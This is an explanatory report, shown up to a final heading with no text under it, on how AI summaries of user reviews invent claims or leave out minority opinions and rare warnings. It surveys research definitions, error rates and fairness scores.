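# Hallucination and omission in AI summaries of user reviews

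## What is an abstractive opinion summary, and what counts as an error in it?

An opinion summary is a short text that reports what a set of reviewers thought of one product, place or work. Shops, travel sites and app stores hold far more reviews than anyone will read, and a summary spares customers most of that reading. Apple, for example, added these summaries to its App Store with iOS 18.4. It uses several language models in sequence to reduce an app's reviews to a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters.

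*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) defines the task formally. The input is a set of reviews, each a list of sentences. The method first joins these sentences into one text, C, and a summariser, S, then turns C into a few sentences, S(C). A user may also want a summary of a single aspect, a, which is a feature that reviewers comment on, such as cleanliness or price. That summary depends on both C and a, and is written S(C | a).

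This sets the form of the task but not which opinions the summary should include. Amplayo (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Opinion Summarization of Multiple Reviews*, requires the content to be salient, meaning informative and present in several reviews. Hosking, Tang and Lapata, in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*, ask that a summary reflect the balance of opinion, bring out the popular views and omit needless detail. Summarizing therefore involves leaving things out, and a missing opinion is an error only relative to some standard of what the summary should have included.

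### Copying and rewording

An extractive system copies sentences from the reviews. An abstractive system generates new wording, usually one word at a time. In Amplayo's notation the probability of a summary y, given the reviews R, is a product over its words:

p(y | R) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | R, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each word depends on the reviews and on the words already generated, but the formula doesn't restrict the output to what reviewers wrote. An abstractive system can therefore combine forty remarks about the staff into one readable sentence, but it can also make claims that no reviewer made. *OpinioRAG* (2025) describes extractive summaries as consistent with their sources but wordy and disjointed, and abstractive ones as fluent but prone to invention.

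Copying sentences from reviews does not fully prevent errors. Amplayo notes that a sentence such as "It is good" loses its meaning outside the review that explained what "it" was. The choice of sentences can also mislead readers about the reviewers as a group, even when every quotation is genuine. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, cite earlier work in which both extractive and abstractive systems favour the majority view.

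Abstractive systems developed slowly at first because they lacked training data. News sites often publish summaries alongside their articles, but review sites had nothing similar, and Amplayo considers writing enough of them by hand practically impossible. In *MeanSum*, Chu and Liu (2018) trained a model on reviews alone, averaged its numerical representations of several reviews, and decoded the average into a new text. Amplayo instead created training data by treating a real review as a summary, generating noisy versions of it, and training a model to recover the original from them. Large language models made both methods largely unnecessary. Bhaskar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to summarise what reviewers said about a particular aspect, such as the service. Sets of a hundred hotel reviews exceeded its input limit, so in some versions they split the text into chunks,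 summarised each chunk and then summarised the summaries. Hosking and colleagues group review sentences by meaning, retrieve the groups that hold popular opinions and prompt a language model to write from those. By 2025 online shops were using such pipelines. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a production system that extracts pairs of aspect and sentiment from customer reviews and uses the five most frequent aspects to guide the summary.

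### Ten hotel reviews and three faulty summaries

Suppose ten guests review a hotel. Seven say the rooms are clean and one says they are dirty. Two complain of noise at night, including one of the seven who said the rooms were clean. One reports only food poisoning. Nobody mentions a pool.

| Claim | Reviews that support it | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms were clean | 7 | 70% |
| There was noise at night | 2 | 20% |
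| The rooms were dirty | 1 | 10% |
| A guest got food poisoning | 1 | 10% |
| The hotel has a heated pool | 0 | 0% |

A claim is supported if at least one review states or implies it. Its prevalence is the share of the source reviews that do so. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) bases its proposed measure on this share. Support should be judged fairly strictly. Malon told human judges that a review praising clean rooms does not imply that the room was "clean and bright", because clean rooms can be dark. The choice of denominator also matters. Only eight of the ten reviewers mention cleanliness, and seven of them approve, so the approval rate is seven in ten among all reviewers but seven in eight among those who mention it. A good summary would not present the other two reviewers' silence as disagreement.

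Here are three summaries of the set, each with one main fault:

- "Most guests found the rooms clean, though one called them dirty. Two complained of noise at night and one reported food poisoning. Guests loved the heated pool."
- "All guests found the rooms clean. Two complained of noise at night and one reported food poisoning."
- "Most guests found the rooms clean, though one called them dirty. Two complained of noise at night."

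The heated pool is a hallucination, a claim that no source review supports, even if the hotel has a heated pool. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that a summary may draw on outside knowledge if the result is better and true. But when they had people examine machine-generated one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the hallucinations that brought in outside material were wrong. Summaries of reviews also report opinions. The sentence presents the pool as something guests loved, and the existence of a pool would not make that true.

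"All guests found the rooms clean" is an overstated consensus, which is wording that implies a higher prevalence, or less disagreement, than the reviews show. Seven reviews support the core of the claim, so the error is the word "all". "The rooms were clean" can have the same effect more subtly because it doesn't say who thought so. It is the general view, but readers could take it as an undisputed fact.

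Summaries can also overstate how many reviewers hold a minority view. In one example from Bhaskar and colleagues, a single reviewer wrote that the location was not the best because guests had to drive everywhere. GPT-3.5's summary attributed this view to "a few reviewers" and, in the same sentence, added that the hotel was not centrally located, which went beyond what the reviewer wrote and contradicted other reviews.

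The summary without the food poisoning contains no false statement, so whether it has an error depends on the standard. An omission is the absence of an opinion that a stated standard (frequency, balance or seriousness) requires. Under a frequency standard, there is only a weak case for including one report in ten. Amplayo gives an example with eight real reviews of a bar. Seven praise the beer, and one warns that the bar serves it only slightly below room temperature. The human-written summaries leave the warning out, and Amplayo does not count it as salient. Few readers would object to leaving out a complaint about beer temperature, but the same rule would also leave out the food poisoning at the hotel, which a future guest might most want to know about.

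A standard of balance requires a summary to include both sides of a disputed aspect, so it covers the complaint about the dirty room but not the food poisoning, which nobody disputes. Only a standard of seriousness clearly requires the summary to warn of the food poisoning, and rating schemes do not necessarily include one. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) score product summaries on seven dimensions. Their coverage test deducts points for missing an aspect that reviewers discuss widely, so a summary could omit a single case of food poisoning without losing points on that test.

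### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Research on summaries of single documents, often news articles, usually sorts hallucinations into two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the common definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark about Chinese vaccine trials when the article never mentions them.

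The heated pool is plainly an extrinsic hallucination. Cleanliness is harder to classify, because seven reviews describe the rooms as clean and one describes them as dirty. If contradicting any review makes a claim an intrinsic hallucination, then "The rooms were clean" and "The rooms were dirty" both qualify, as does any other unqualified claim about the rooms' cleanliness. If one supporting review is enough to clear a claim, neither sentence is a hallucination. Summaries of news articles seldom require a choice between these rules, because an article seldom contradicts itself.

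Reviews often disagree. Aghaebe and colleagues used a language model to classify disagreement among film critics on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. In about 40% of the films, critics openly opposed one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. In 366 films, more than half the critics disagreed on an aspect.

Attributing opinions to reviewers removes much of the difficulty. "Seven guests found the rooms clean and one found them dirty" contradicts no review, because it is a claim about the guests, not the rooms. For unattributed claims, it seems reasonable to call an error "intrinsic" only if at least one review contradicts the claim and none supports it. "The hotel was quiet at night" would qualify, since two reviewers complained of noise and none praised the quiet.

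Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses the document's own content, and an extrinsic one adds something new. The summary sentence "One guest blamed food poisoning on a dirty room", for example, joins complaints from two separate reviewers. The error is intrinsic by their definition because all the sentence's parts come from the reviews, but extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition because no review contradicts it.

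Later work has stretched the terms further. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the loss of crucial details as intrinsic hallucination, which would make the missing food poisoning a hallucination. It is clearer to keep omission separate, because an omission, unlike an invented claim, leaves no text to check. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models in general, judges extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data. That test suits reviews poorly, because if the training data included the hotel's own advertisement, the pool could pass even though no guest had mentioned it. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

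### What "faithful" and "factual" mean

Papers on review summaries use "faithful" and "factual" in nearly opposite ways. Maynez and colleagues call a summary faithful if the document supports everything in it, and factual if it is true of the world. Ji and colleagues follow them, but note that other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

Bhaskar and colleagues redefine factuality and faithfulness. A summary is factual if at least one review supports each claim. If five reviewers found the rooms small and three found them large, "The rooms were large" is still factual. A faithful summary reports the views with the most support. Given five complaints about small rooms and eight about dusty carpets, a faithful summary with space for only one would mention the carpets. They argue that the two properties nearly coincide for news articles,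 which rarely contain conflicting opinions, but that a summary of reviews can be factual without being faithful.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2024), in *LFOSum*, build on that work, also with hotel reviews, and almost swap the labels. Their "sentiment factuality" tests whether a sentence matches the most frequent sentiment in the retrieved review sentences. Their "opinion faithfulness" tests whether its opinion is consistent with opinions found there. Siledar and colleagues use "faithfulness" for support from the reviews, with a penalty for overgeneralising, and score agreement with the majority under another name. The one sentence "The rooms were dirty" shows how far apart these usages are:

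| Work | Meaning of "faithful" | Meaning of "factual" | "The rooms were dirty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | The source supports it | True of the world | Faithful if one review is enough; factual only if the rooms really were dirty |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Reflects the views with most support | Some review backs it | Factual but not faithful |
| Nayeem and Rafiei | Consistent with opinions in the evidence | Matches the most frequent sentiment | Faithful but not factual |
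| Siledar and colleagues | Supported and not overgeneralised | Not among their dimensions | Supported, but open to a penalty for overgeneralising |

Newer work does not consistently use "faithful" in Bhaskar and colleagues' sense. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) and *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) both use it for content that the input supports. Apple calls faithful representation of the reviews "groundedness". A high faithfulness score may therefore mean that the summary invents little or that it sides with the majority, and a summary can do much better on one measure than on the other. Malon similarly criticizes earlier evaluations for counting a summary as fully faithful if even one review supported it, and argues that a good summary statement should follow from many reviews.

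From here on, this report uses "supported" and "prevalence" instead of those two words, except when one of them is in the name of a paper's own score. Anyone with the reviews can check whether a claim is supported and count its prevalence. Entailment models, which are classifiers that estimate whether one text implies another, can partly automate this. Neither measure accounts for how much a claim matters. The dirty room and the food poisoning each have one supporter and a prevalence of 10%, so putting the food poisoning first requires a separate judgement of seriousness.

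## How do summaries come to say things no reviewer said?

A claim that no reviewer made can come from the model's training text, such as reviews of other hotels, or from a real remark that the summariser altered. Which is more likely depends on how the summariser works, and that has changed a great deal since 2018.

### Averaging the reviews

MeanSum, Chu and Liu's model from 2018, has two main parts. An encoder turns each review into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and a decoder turns a vector back into text. In training, the decoder has to reproduce each review from its own vector. To summarise k reviews, the model takes the mean of their vectors,

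z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / k

and the same decoder writes a text from z̄. The encoder then turns that text into a vector as well, and training favours texts whose vectors resemble those of the reviews.

This procedure doesn't check individual claims. The decoder has learned to write reviews, so its output includes the incidental details that reviews usually contain. From eight reviews of a Las Vegas nail salon, MeanSum produced a first-person account of a visit on a busy Saturday afternoon, though none of the eight customers mentioned a Saturday. Chu and Liu also found summaries that named the wrong city. MeanSum lacks attention, the mechanism that lets later models use particular words of the input as they generate text, so its decoder works from the averaged vector alone. Over 99% of the four-word sequences in its summaries appear in none of the source reviews. This figure shows how loosely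 the output follows the input, but it doesn't measure hallucination, because a good paraphrase also uses new sequences.

*Convex Aggregation for Opinion Summarization* (Iso, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric reason why averaging review vectors tends to produce stock phrases. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the mean is shorter than the originals. On Yelp reviews, the typical vector length fell from 9.97 for a single review to 4.10 for the mean of eight. The mean of eight vectors with unrelated directions would have a length of about 3.5 (9.97 divided by √8), so much of what distinguished the individual reviews probably cancelled out. Shorter vectors also decoded into shorter, more predictable text.

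One of their examples is a ramen restaurant in Phoenix. The eight reviews discuss the broth, the noodles and the owner's training in Japan. The summary generated from the plain average of the review vectors praises delicious food, friendly staff and "very reasonable" prices. No reviewer mentions prices, but restaurant reviews often do. The averaged vector retained little specific content, so the decoder produced a typical restaurant review.

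The remedy that Iso and colleagues propose, COOP, replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

z = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1

COOP looks for the combination whose decoded text shares the most words with the input reviews. In practice it averages some or all of the reviews, which gives 255 possible combinations for eight reviews. Words that appear in no review lower a candidate's score, so the search discourages invented content. For the ramen restaurant, it chose a summary that mentions the ramen and the broth and drops the claim about prices.

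COOP improved support only modestly. Three human judges checked the sentences generated for Yelp businesses and found no support for 26.2% of them with COOP, compared with 29.4% with plain averaging and 28.2% with CopyCat, a 2020 model by Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov. CopyCat is also an autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input, but Iso and colleagues list it separately from the plain-averaging systems. The judges considered CopyCat much less informative than plain averaging, yet found its sentences slightly better supported, so generic text can still be accurate to the reviews. For example, most sets of restaurant reviews support "The food is delicious." Averaging explains why the invented claims were so ordinary, but most of them remained when COOP improved the average.

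### Learning to add what the reviews lack

Training examples can also teach a model to invent details. Human-written summaries are scarce, so many researchers have treated one review of a product as the summary of the others. The chosen review usually contains something the others lack, such as a complaint about a broken handle or a mention that the product was a present for a sister. Learning to reproduce that review trains the model to write details that are not in its input, which is hallucination when the model is in use.

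Siledar, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesize, if you do not have*, tried to avoid this by selecting the stand-in summaries more carefully. They accepted a review only if it closely resembled eight others in wording and meaning, and built 945,000 training examples this way. On Amazon products, the resulting model scored 0.68 on FactCC, an automatic test of whether the source supports a summary. An earlier model, MultimodalSum, scored 0.46, and its summary of a teapot's reviews contained details that no reviewer had given. The two models scored the same or nearly the same on two other automatic tests. These results fit the explanation, but the models differed in more than their training examples, so the gap on FactCC may have other causes. The team also trained a version on randomly paired reviews, which would have been a cleaner comparison, but reported only how closely its summaries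 matched the human-written ones.

Summaries by human experts carry a similar risk when the experts know more than the reviewers wrote. *OpinioRAG* pairs TripAdvisor reviews of 500 hotels with the pros and cons published by Oyster, a site whose staff inspect hotels in person. An inspector may notice a missing coffee maker that no guest mentioned. A model trained to reproduce Oyster's text would have to guess at such facts. *OpinioRAG* uses the pairs only for testing, and removes an expert's sentence if its topic term appears in none of the user reviews. The remaining sentences can still make claims about a topic that no guest made.

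Training on a fixed format can have a related effect. In *Template-based Abstractive Microblog Opinion Summarisation*, Bilal, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked journalists to summarise clusters of 20 to 50 tweets using a template: the main story, then the majority opinion, then any minority opinions. They then trained BART, an existing language model, further on these summaries. When they checked 30 of the model's summaries by hand, eight contained invented content. Four of these combined material from the tweets wrongly, and the other four added something from outside the tweets.

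One of the eight reversed the public mood. It correctly reported that the United States led the world in coronavirus cases and deaths, but then stated that the majority were "pleased" about it. Another said that the majority called the sex offender Rolf Harris a "terrorist", a word that no tweet in the cluster used about him. The template may have contributed to both errors, because the model had learned to write a sentence about the majority next. The model also read only about 1,000 characters of each cluster, roughly a fifth to a third of a typical one, so its input often didn't show what most people thought.

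Eight in 30 is 27%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Tweets about news events also differ from hotel reviews. And human experts judged that the fine-tuned versions of BART reflected the opinions in the journalists' summaries much better than the original did.

### Stretching a real remark

Large language models can summarise reviews without averaging vectors or being trained on review summaries, and they seldom produce anything as detached from the input as the Saturday visit. Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-3.5's hotel summaries at 2.85 to 2.88 out of 3 for how well the reviews supported them. The typical mistake was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one guest's driving that a hotel was not centrally located. This does not follow, because a hotel beside the main square can still be a long drive from the theme parks. Such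 errors are easy to miss because the invented part is small and matches the reviews in topic and tone.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, found the same pattern outside reviews. They gave five language models sets of news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted summary of one subtopic. They then examined the faulty points in the news summaries by hand. Outright fabrication made up 0% to 9% of each model's errors, and distorted details, including one person's opinion presented as a general claim, made up 9% to 37%. Most of the remaining errors were points that were off topic, redundant or too vague to be useful.

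The distinction matters because the paper reports much higher headline rates, with up to 45% of the content in news summaries and 75% in conversation summaries counted as "hallucinated". Those figures include every point that failed to match a prepared list of correct ones, including true but irrelevant remarks. If fabrications were 9% of the errors and errors were 45% of the points, fabrications would be about 4% of all points. This report's definition of hallucination also covers some of the distorted details, so the rate would lie somewhere between 4% and 45%.

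Asking for a summary of something the reviews don't mention can also lead a model to invent content. Belem and colleagues asked the models about subtopics that fit the general theme but appeared in none of the documents, and told them to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in as many as 79% of cases and GPT-4o in as many as 44%. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, did best, but it still wrote a summary about 29% of the time on news articles. The models made this mistake more often as the number of documents grew.

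Belem and colleagues point out that review summarisers can have the same problem. A travel site might use one list of aspects for every hotel and ask for a paragraph on each. The instruction "Summarise what guests said about the pool" then presupposes that guests said something, even for the ten reviews of the hotel with no pool. Systems that first extract the aspects from the reviews largely avoid this problem if they extract them correctly.

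### Summarising summaries

Bhaskar and colleagues sorted sentences from hotel reviews by aspect, then had GPT-3.5 summarise them in chunks and summarise the results again until they were short enough. After the first round, GPT-3.5 worked only from its earlier summaries. Suppose the first round reduces "two guests heard traffic at night" to "some guests found the hotel noisy", and the next shortens this to "the hotel is noisy". Each step looks like a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but nothing in the second round's input shows that the complaint was only about the nights.

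To measure the effect, the researchers split the summaries into simple claims and used an entailment model to count the review sentences that implied each one. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the model found no supporting sentence.

| System | Hotels | Amazon products | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive system (copies sentences) | 8.1% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5, all reviews at once | not tested | 28.0% | 27.2% |
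| GPT-3.5, one round of chunks | 18.7% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5, repeated rounds | 22.8% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| FewSum | not tested | 76.9% | 52.3% |

Repeated summarising raised the rate of unsupported claims on all three datasets, by two to four percentage points. The rise was similar, from 23.7% to 27.4%, when the researchers grouped the hotel reviews by star rating instead of by aspect. Errors therefore seem to build up with repeated summarising, but most of the unsupported claims were already there after the first round.

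FewSum, a 2020 model that Bražinskas and colleagues fine-tuned on a few human-written summaries, has by far the worst figures. Its invented claims also differed in kind from the one about reasonable prices at the ramen restaurant. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its wording was more specific than GPT-3.5's, and attributed this to detailed but hallucinated viewpoints.

These percentages include measurement error as well as hallucination. The extractive system copies its sentences from the reviews, so in principle every claim it makes has support. Its 8% to 10% must come from the measurement. Either the splitting step changed the meaning of a sentence or the entailment model missed a match. Subtracting 8 points from the other rows would not correct for this error, which is probably larger for summaries that paraphrase, because copied wording is the easiest to match.

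The researchers' own ratings are another reason to be cautious about the 76.9% figure. On a sample of Amazon and Yelp products, they scored FewSum at 2.74 out of 3 for support in the reviews and GPT-3.5 at 2.63. If FewSum had really invented three-quarters of its claims about Amazon products, it probably would not have scored higher than GPT-3.5. These scores aren't conclusive either, because agreement among the three raters on this question was only fair, a grade below moderate. The 76.9% figure is good evidence that something was wrong with FewSum's summaries, but only weakly indicates how often it invented claims.

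The figures for hotels and products are not directly comparable. A hotel in the study had about 900 review sentences and a product about 75, so each claim about a hotel could be checked against about twelve times as many sentences. This may be one reason why the unsupported rates are lower for hotels, although the hotel summaries also had to cover far more text. Having more sentences to match helps vague claims most. AceSum, an abstractive system whose hotel summaries were the most generic in the study, had an unsupported rate of 7.7%, slightly lower than the rate for the system that copied from reviews.

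### More documents and longer summaries

Belem and colleagues tested whether models hallucinate more when given more documents, using 500 sets each of two, three, four, five and ten documents. For most models the error rate changed by no more than about five percentage points, though for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, it rose by up to ten. The share of the correct points that the models found fell much more clearly, so extra documents led mainly to omissions.

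It is uncertain how far this result carries over to reviews. The experiment used ten documents totalling about 7,500 words, less than half the length of the hundred hotel reviews that Bhaskar and colleagues summarised. The documents were also synthetic and contained no contradictions, whereas reviewers often contradict one another. A model that has to reconcile "spacious" with "cramped" might invent a compromise, such as "rooms vary by floor", and this experiment could not have detected that kind of error.

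The length of the summary also matters. In Belem and colleagues' tests, points near the end of a summary were less accurate than earlier ones, apart from some vague opening remarks. Part of this drop in accuracy may not be invention, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to close with a "takeaway" that stressed the main point, which Belem and colleagues class as correct but uninformative. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that hallucinations also increase towards the end of summaries of single long documents, and more strongly in longer summaries. The problem should therefore be smaller in Apple's summaries, which are limited to 300 characters, than on a hotel page with twenty pros and cons.

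### Measurements on newer models

The GPT-3.5 model in Bhaskar and colleagues' study was text-davinci-002, from 2022. Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models in 2024, and their 2025 paper, *OpinioRAG*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three small open models. The hotels in *OpinioRAG* have about 1,500 reviews each. For each topic, such as Wi-Fi or fitness facilities, the system retrieves the most relevant sentences and asks a model to write one short statement from them.

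When the model was given only ten retrieved sentences per topic, the sentiment of its statement matched the most common sentiment in the evidence 87% to 90% of the time. Roughly one statement in nine was more positive or more negative than the evidence behind it. In the 2024 study, the match rate was 82% to 92%. Nayeem and Rafiei suspect that language models tend toward polite, positive wording, which would soften complaints, but that they also sometimes exaggerate complaints. They did not test this explanation separately.

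These scores cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. Suppose six of the ten sentences describe the Wi-Fi as slow and four describe it as fast. "Fast Wi-Fi" fails the sentiment test, although four guests support it. "Slow Wi-Fi, especially in the lobby" passes, even if nobody mentioned the lobby. The scores also don't cover summaries written by a model that reads all the reviews at once, which the researchers compared only with the experts' pros and cons.

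The older percentages are thus a poor guide to current systems. The newer studies do not supply a replacement, and none of them covers the models released in 2026. It is safer to ask which causes still apply. Averaged vectors, which produced the Saturday visits, have largely disappeared from practice. Repeated summarising is less often necessary, because newer models can process far more text at once. It still has a use, though, because the reviews of an average hotel in *OpinioRAG* run to 207,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than GPT-4o mini's limit of 128,000. Systems that pass text through several models in sequence, as Apple's does, can also still carry an early mistake forward.

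Generalising from a single remark and answering questions about absent topics depend less on input limits. Both can happen with ten short reviews that fit easily into any model's input. Better models may well make these errors less often, but they would have to read the reviews more carefully, since a larger input limit would not help.

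## Why do minority opinions and rare warnings disappear?

Some reviews never reach the model because the system doesn't pass them on. Others reach it, but the summary leaves them out in favor of more common opinions or reduces them to a vague phrase. A better model can help only with the reviews it receives.

### Reviews the model never reads

Processing every review of a popular hotel uses many tokens, so some systems summarise only a sample. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 on reviews of Amazon products and New York hotels, and on election posts. For one hotel, selecting 20 reviews reduced the input from over 54,000 tokens to about 1,500.

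A small random sample will usually miss a rare warning. If one guest in 500 reports food poisoning, a random sample of 20 reviews has a 4% chance of including the report. If five of the 500 report it, the chance of including at least one of their reports is still about 18%.

Marozzo and Iannicelli compared random samples of reviews with samples chosen to match the full set's mix of sentiments, topics and emotions. They had a language model list the topics in each sample and in the full set, then scored the overlap from 0 to 1. With 20 reviews, random samples scored 0.57, and the best of the matching methods scored 0.68. Matching sentiment alone scored 0.56, so keeping the right share of complaints did little to preserve their topics.

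Choosing a sample that matches the mix of topics in the reviews can even leave out the rarest topics. The fastest of the Marozzo and Iannicelli methods multiplies each topic's share of the reviews by the sample size and rounds the result to get a quota. In a sample of 20, a topic that accounts for 2% of the reviews gets a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the method rejects every review mainly about that topic. A random sample would include at least one such review about a third of the time. The method also considers reviews in order of how many common topic words they contain, so unusual ones come last. Marozzo and Iannicelli leave prioritizing safety issues and minority views to future work.

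A length limit on the input has a similar effect. In the study by Bilal and colleagues, one group of tweets was about the singer Miley Cyrus having a homeless man accept an award on her behalf. Most people found it moving, but a minority called it a publicity stunt. The journalist's summary reported both views, but the model's left out the minority view. The researchers found that most of the tweets calling it a stunt were beyond the model's 1,024-character input limit.

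Bilal and colleagues found information loss of this general kind in 12 of the 30 summaries they examined, which made it more common than invented content. For models with a length limit, they first ranked the tweets by how well their words matched the main topic of the group. This may also have favoured the majority, because typical tweets came first and tweets that approached the story from another angle were more likely to fall beyond the limit.

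### Frequency, space and softened wording

Even when a review reaches the summariser, the summary may leave it out because space is limited. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) had eight extractive algorithms each choose 50 tweets from 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election. Neutral tweets made up 7% of the input, so a proportional summary would contain three or four. SumBasic, which favours tweets containing frequent words, chose no neutral tweets, and two neural systems chose one each.

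Small groups don't always lose out this way. Pro-Democratic tweets were also a minority, at 31% of the input, yet they made up 46% of SumBasic's summary. A likely reason is that SumBasic counts words rather than people, so a minority whose members repeat the same words can be well represented. A lone report of food poisoning lacks that repetition. Newer systems can have the same weakness if they select by frequency before writing. The production system described earlier, which builds its summaries around the five most frequent aspects, could drop the report if food safety ranked sixth.

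A tight word limit makes it harder to include minority opinions. For *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize tweets about the allergy drug Claritin at different lengths. One-sentence summaries represented men's and women's tweets least evenly, three-sentence summaries did so most evenly, and five-sentence summaries fell in between. More space helped only up to a point, at least for this model and set of tweets.

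A summary can also keep an opinion but make it too vague to be useful. Aghaebe and colleagues describe an "opinion smoothing problem", in which a summariser merges detailed and differing opinions into a single sentiment. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four reviews of a chair. One reviewer complained that the footrest was unstable, the colour was wrong and the quality was poor. An earlier GPT-3.5 model wrote only that some reviewers questioned the chair's quality. Another reviewer used the chair to care for elderly people, and a buyer with the same purpose would want to know that the footrest was unstable.

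People also soften warnings when they write summaries. In a set of Yelp reviews that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a customer of a Mexican restaurant was served pink beef on one visit. On the next visit, the customer and a friend ate the same burrito platter, and both fell ill the following day. The human-written summary recommends the margaritas and calls the rest of the food "average at best".

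### When is leaving something out an error?

The first section introduced standards of frequency, balance and seriousness. More exact versions of these standards lead to different conclusions about that section's ten hotel reviews, which include seven reports of clean rooms, one of a dirty room, two of noise and one of food poisoning.

Under a proportional standard, each opinion's share of the summary matches its share of the reviews. If one of a hotel's ten reviews mentions food poisoning, it gets about five words in a 50-word summary, just enough for "One guest reported food poisoning." In a 20-word summary it gets two words, too few to describe what happened. If only one review in a hundred mentioned it, even the 50-word summary would have no room for it.

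An equal standard gives each side of a dispute the same space. The guest with the dirty room then gets as much space as the seven who found their rooms clean, so readers may think opinion was evenly split. As before, the standard does not require a mention of the food poisoning, because nobody disputes it. Even if all praise counted as one side and all complaints as the other, the noise and the dirty room could fill the space for complaints and leave out the food poisoning.

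*Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser version of equality, in which each stance on a topic should appear whatever its share. This avoids presenting a seven-to-one split as an even one. It would protect the food poisoning report only if someone had made food safety one of the topics.

Under a severity-based standard, a summary of any length must mention a danger even if only one review reports it. The sentence "Most guests found the rooms clean, but one reported food poisoning" does this in eleven words.

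| Standard | Dirty room | Food poisoning, 50 words | Food poisoning, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | About five words | About five words | Too little space |
| Equal | Same space as clean rooms | Not required | Not required |
| Severity-based | Not required | Required | Required |

Prioritizing warnings by severity is also difficult, because someone has to decide what counts as a danger, and a single report may be mistaken or malicious. A hotel with 1,500 reviews could easily have a few reports of upset stomachs, and a summary that led with them would make an ordinary hotel look dangerous. Stating the number of reports would reduce this problem without hiding the warning.

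Dash and colleagues do not favor any one notion of fairness and point out that different applications may need different ones. For reviews, it seems reasonable to use a severity rule for dangers and a proportional rule for most other opinions. The measures in the rest of this section test only how well a summary represents groups of reviewers, so they cannot be used to distinguish a report of food poisoning from a complaint about the curtains.

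### Scoring under-representation

Zhang and colleagues turn the proportional standard into a set of scores. They divide the reviews into r groups, for example by sentiment or star rating. For each group v, pₓ(v) is its share of the source text and p_y(v) is its share of the summary.

The Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) checks whether any group falls too far below its share:

BUR = 1 if p_y(v) < τ · pₓ(v) for at least one group v, and 0 otherwise

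Here τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, which the researchers set at 0.8. Averaged over many summaries, BUR gives the percentage that are unfair. The Unfair Error Rate (UER) measures the size of the shortfall:

UER = (1/r) Σᵥ sᵥ, where sᵥ = max(0, pₓ(v) − p_y(v))

Second-Order Fairness (SOF) measures how unevenly the shortfalls fall on the groups, with s̄ as their mean:

SOF = (1/r) Σᵥ |sᵥ − s̄|

Suppose positive reviews supply 70% of the source text and negative reviews 30%, while the summary is 85% positive and 15% negative. To count as fair, the summary would need a negative share of at least 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. Its negative share is only 0.15, so BUR is 1. That share is also 0.15 below the negative share of the source, while the positive share has no shortfall, so UER is (0 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.075.

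SOF is also 0.075 here. With two groups, the two scores are always equal for a single summary, because any space that one group loses goes to the other. SOF becomes useful when you average the shortfalls over many summaries first. If half the summaries underrepresent men and half underrepresent women by the same amount, UER stays high but SOF falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues seem to have calculated it this way, since they report a UER of 7.53 percentage points and an SOF of 0.17 for the Claritin tweets, which have two groups.

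The tolerance comes from American employment practice. Dash and colleagues describe a rule under which a group suffers an adverse impact if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The employment rule is slightly stricter than BUR. In the example above, a summary that is 75% positive and 25% negative passes BUR because 0.25 exceeds 0.24, but it fails the employment rule because the negative reviews' selection rate (25/30) is only 78% of the positive reviews' rate (75/70).

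Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the tolerance τ for everyday uses such as product reviews, down to 0 if each group only has to appear. But at τ = 0 a group fails their formula only if its share is negative, so a summary that ignored every complaint would pass. Requiring each group to appear would take a separate test that its share, p_y(v), is above zero.

### Deciding which reviewers a word came from

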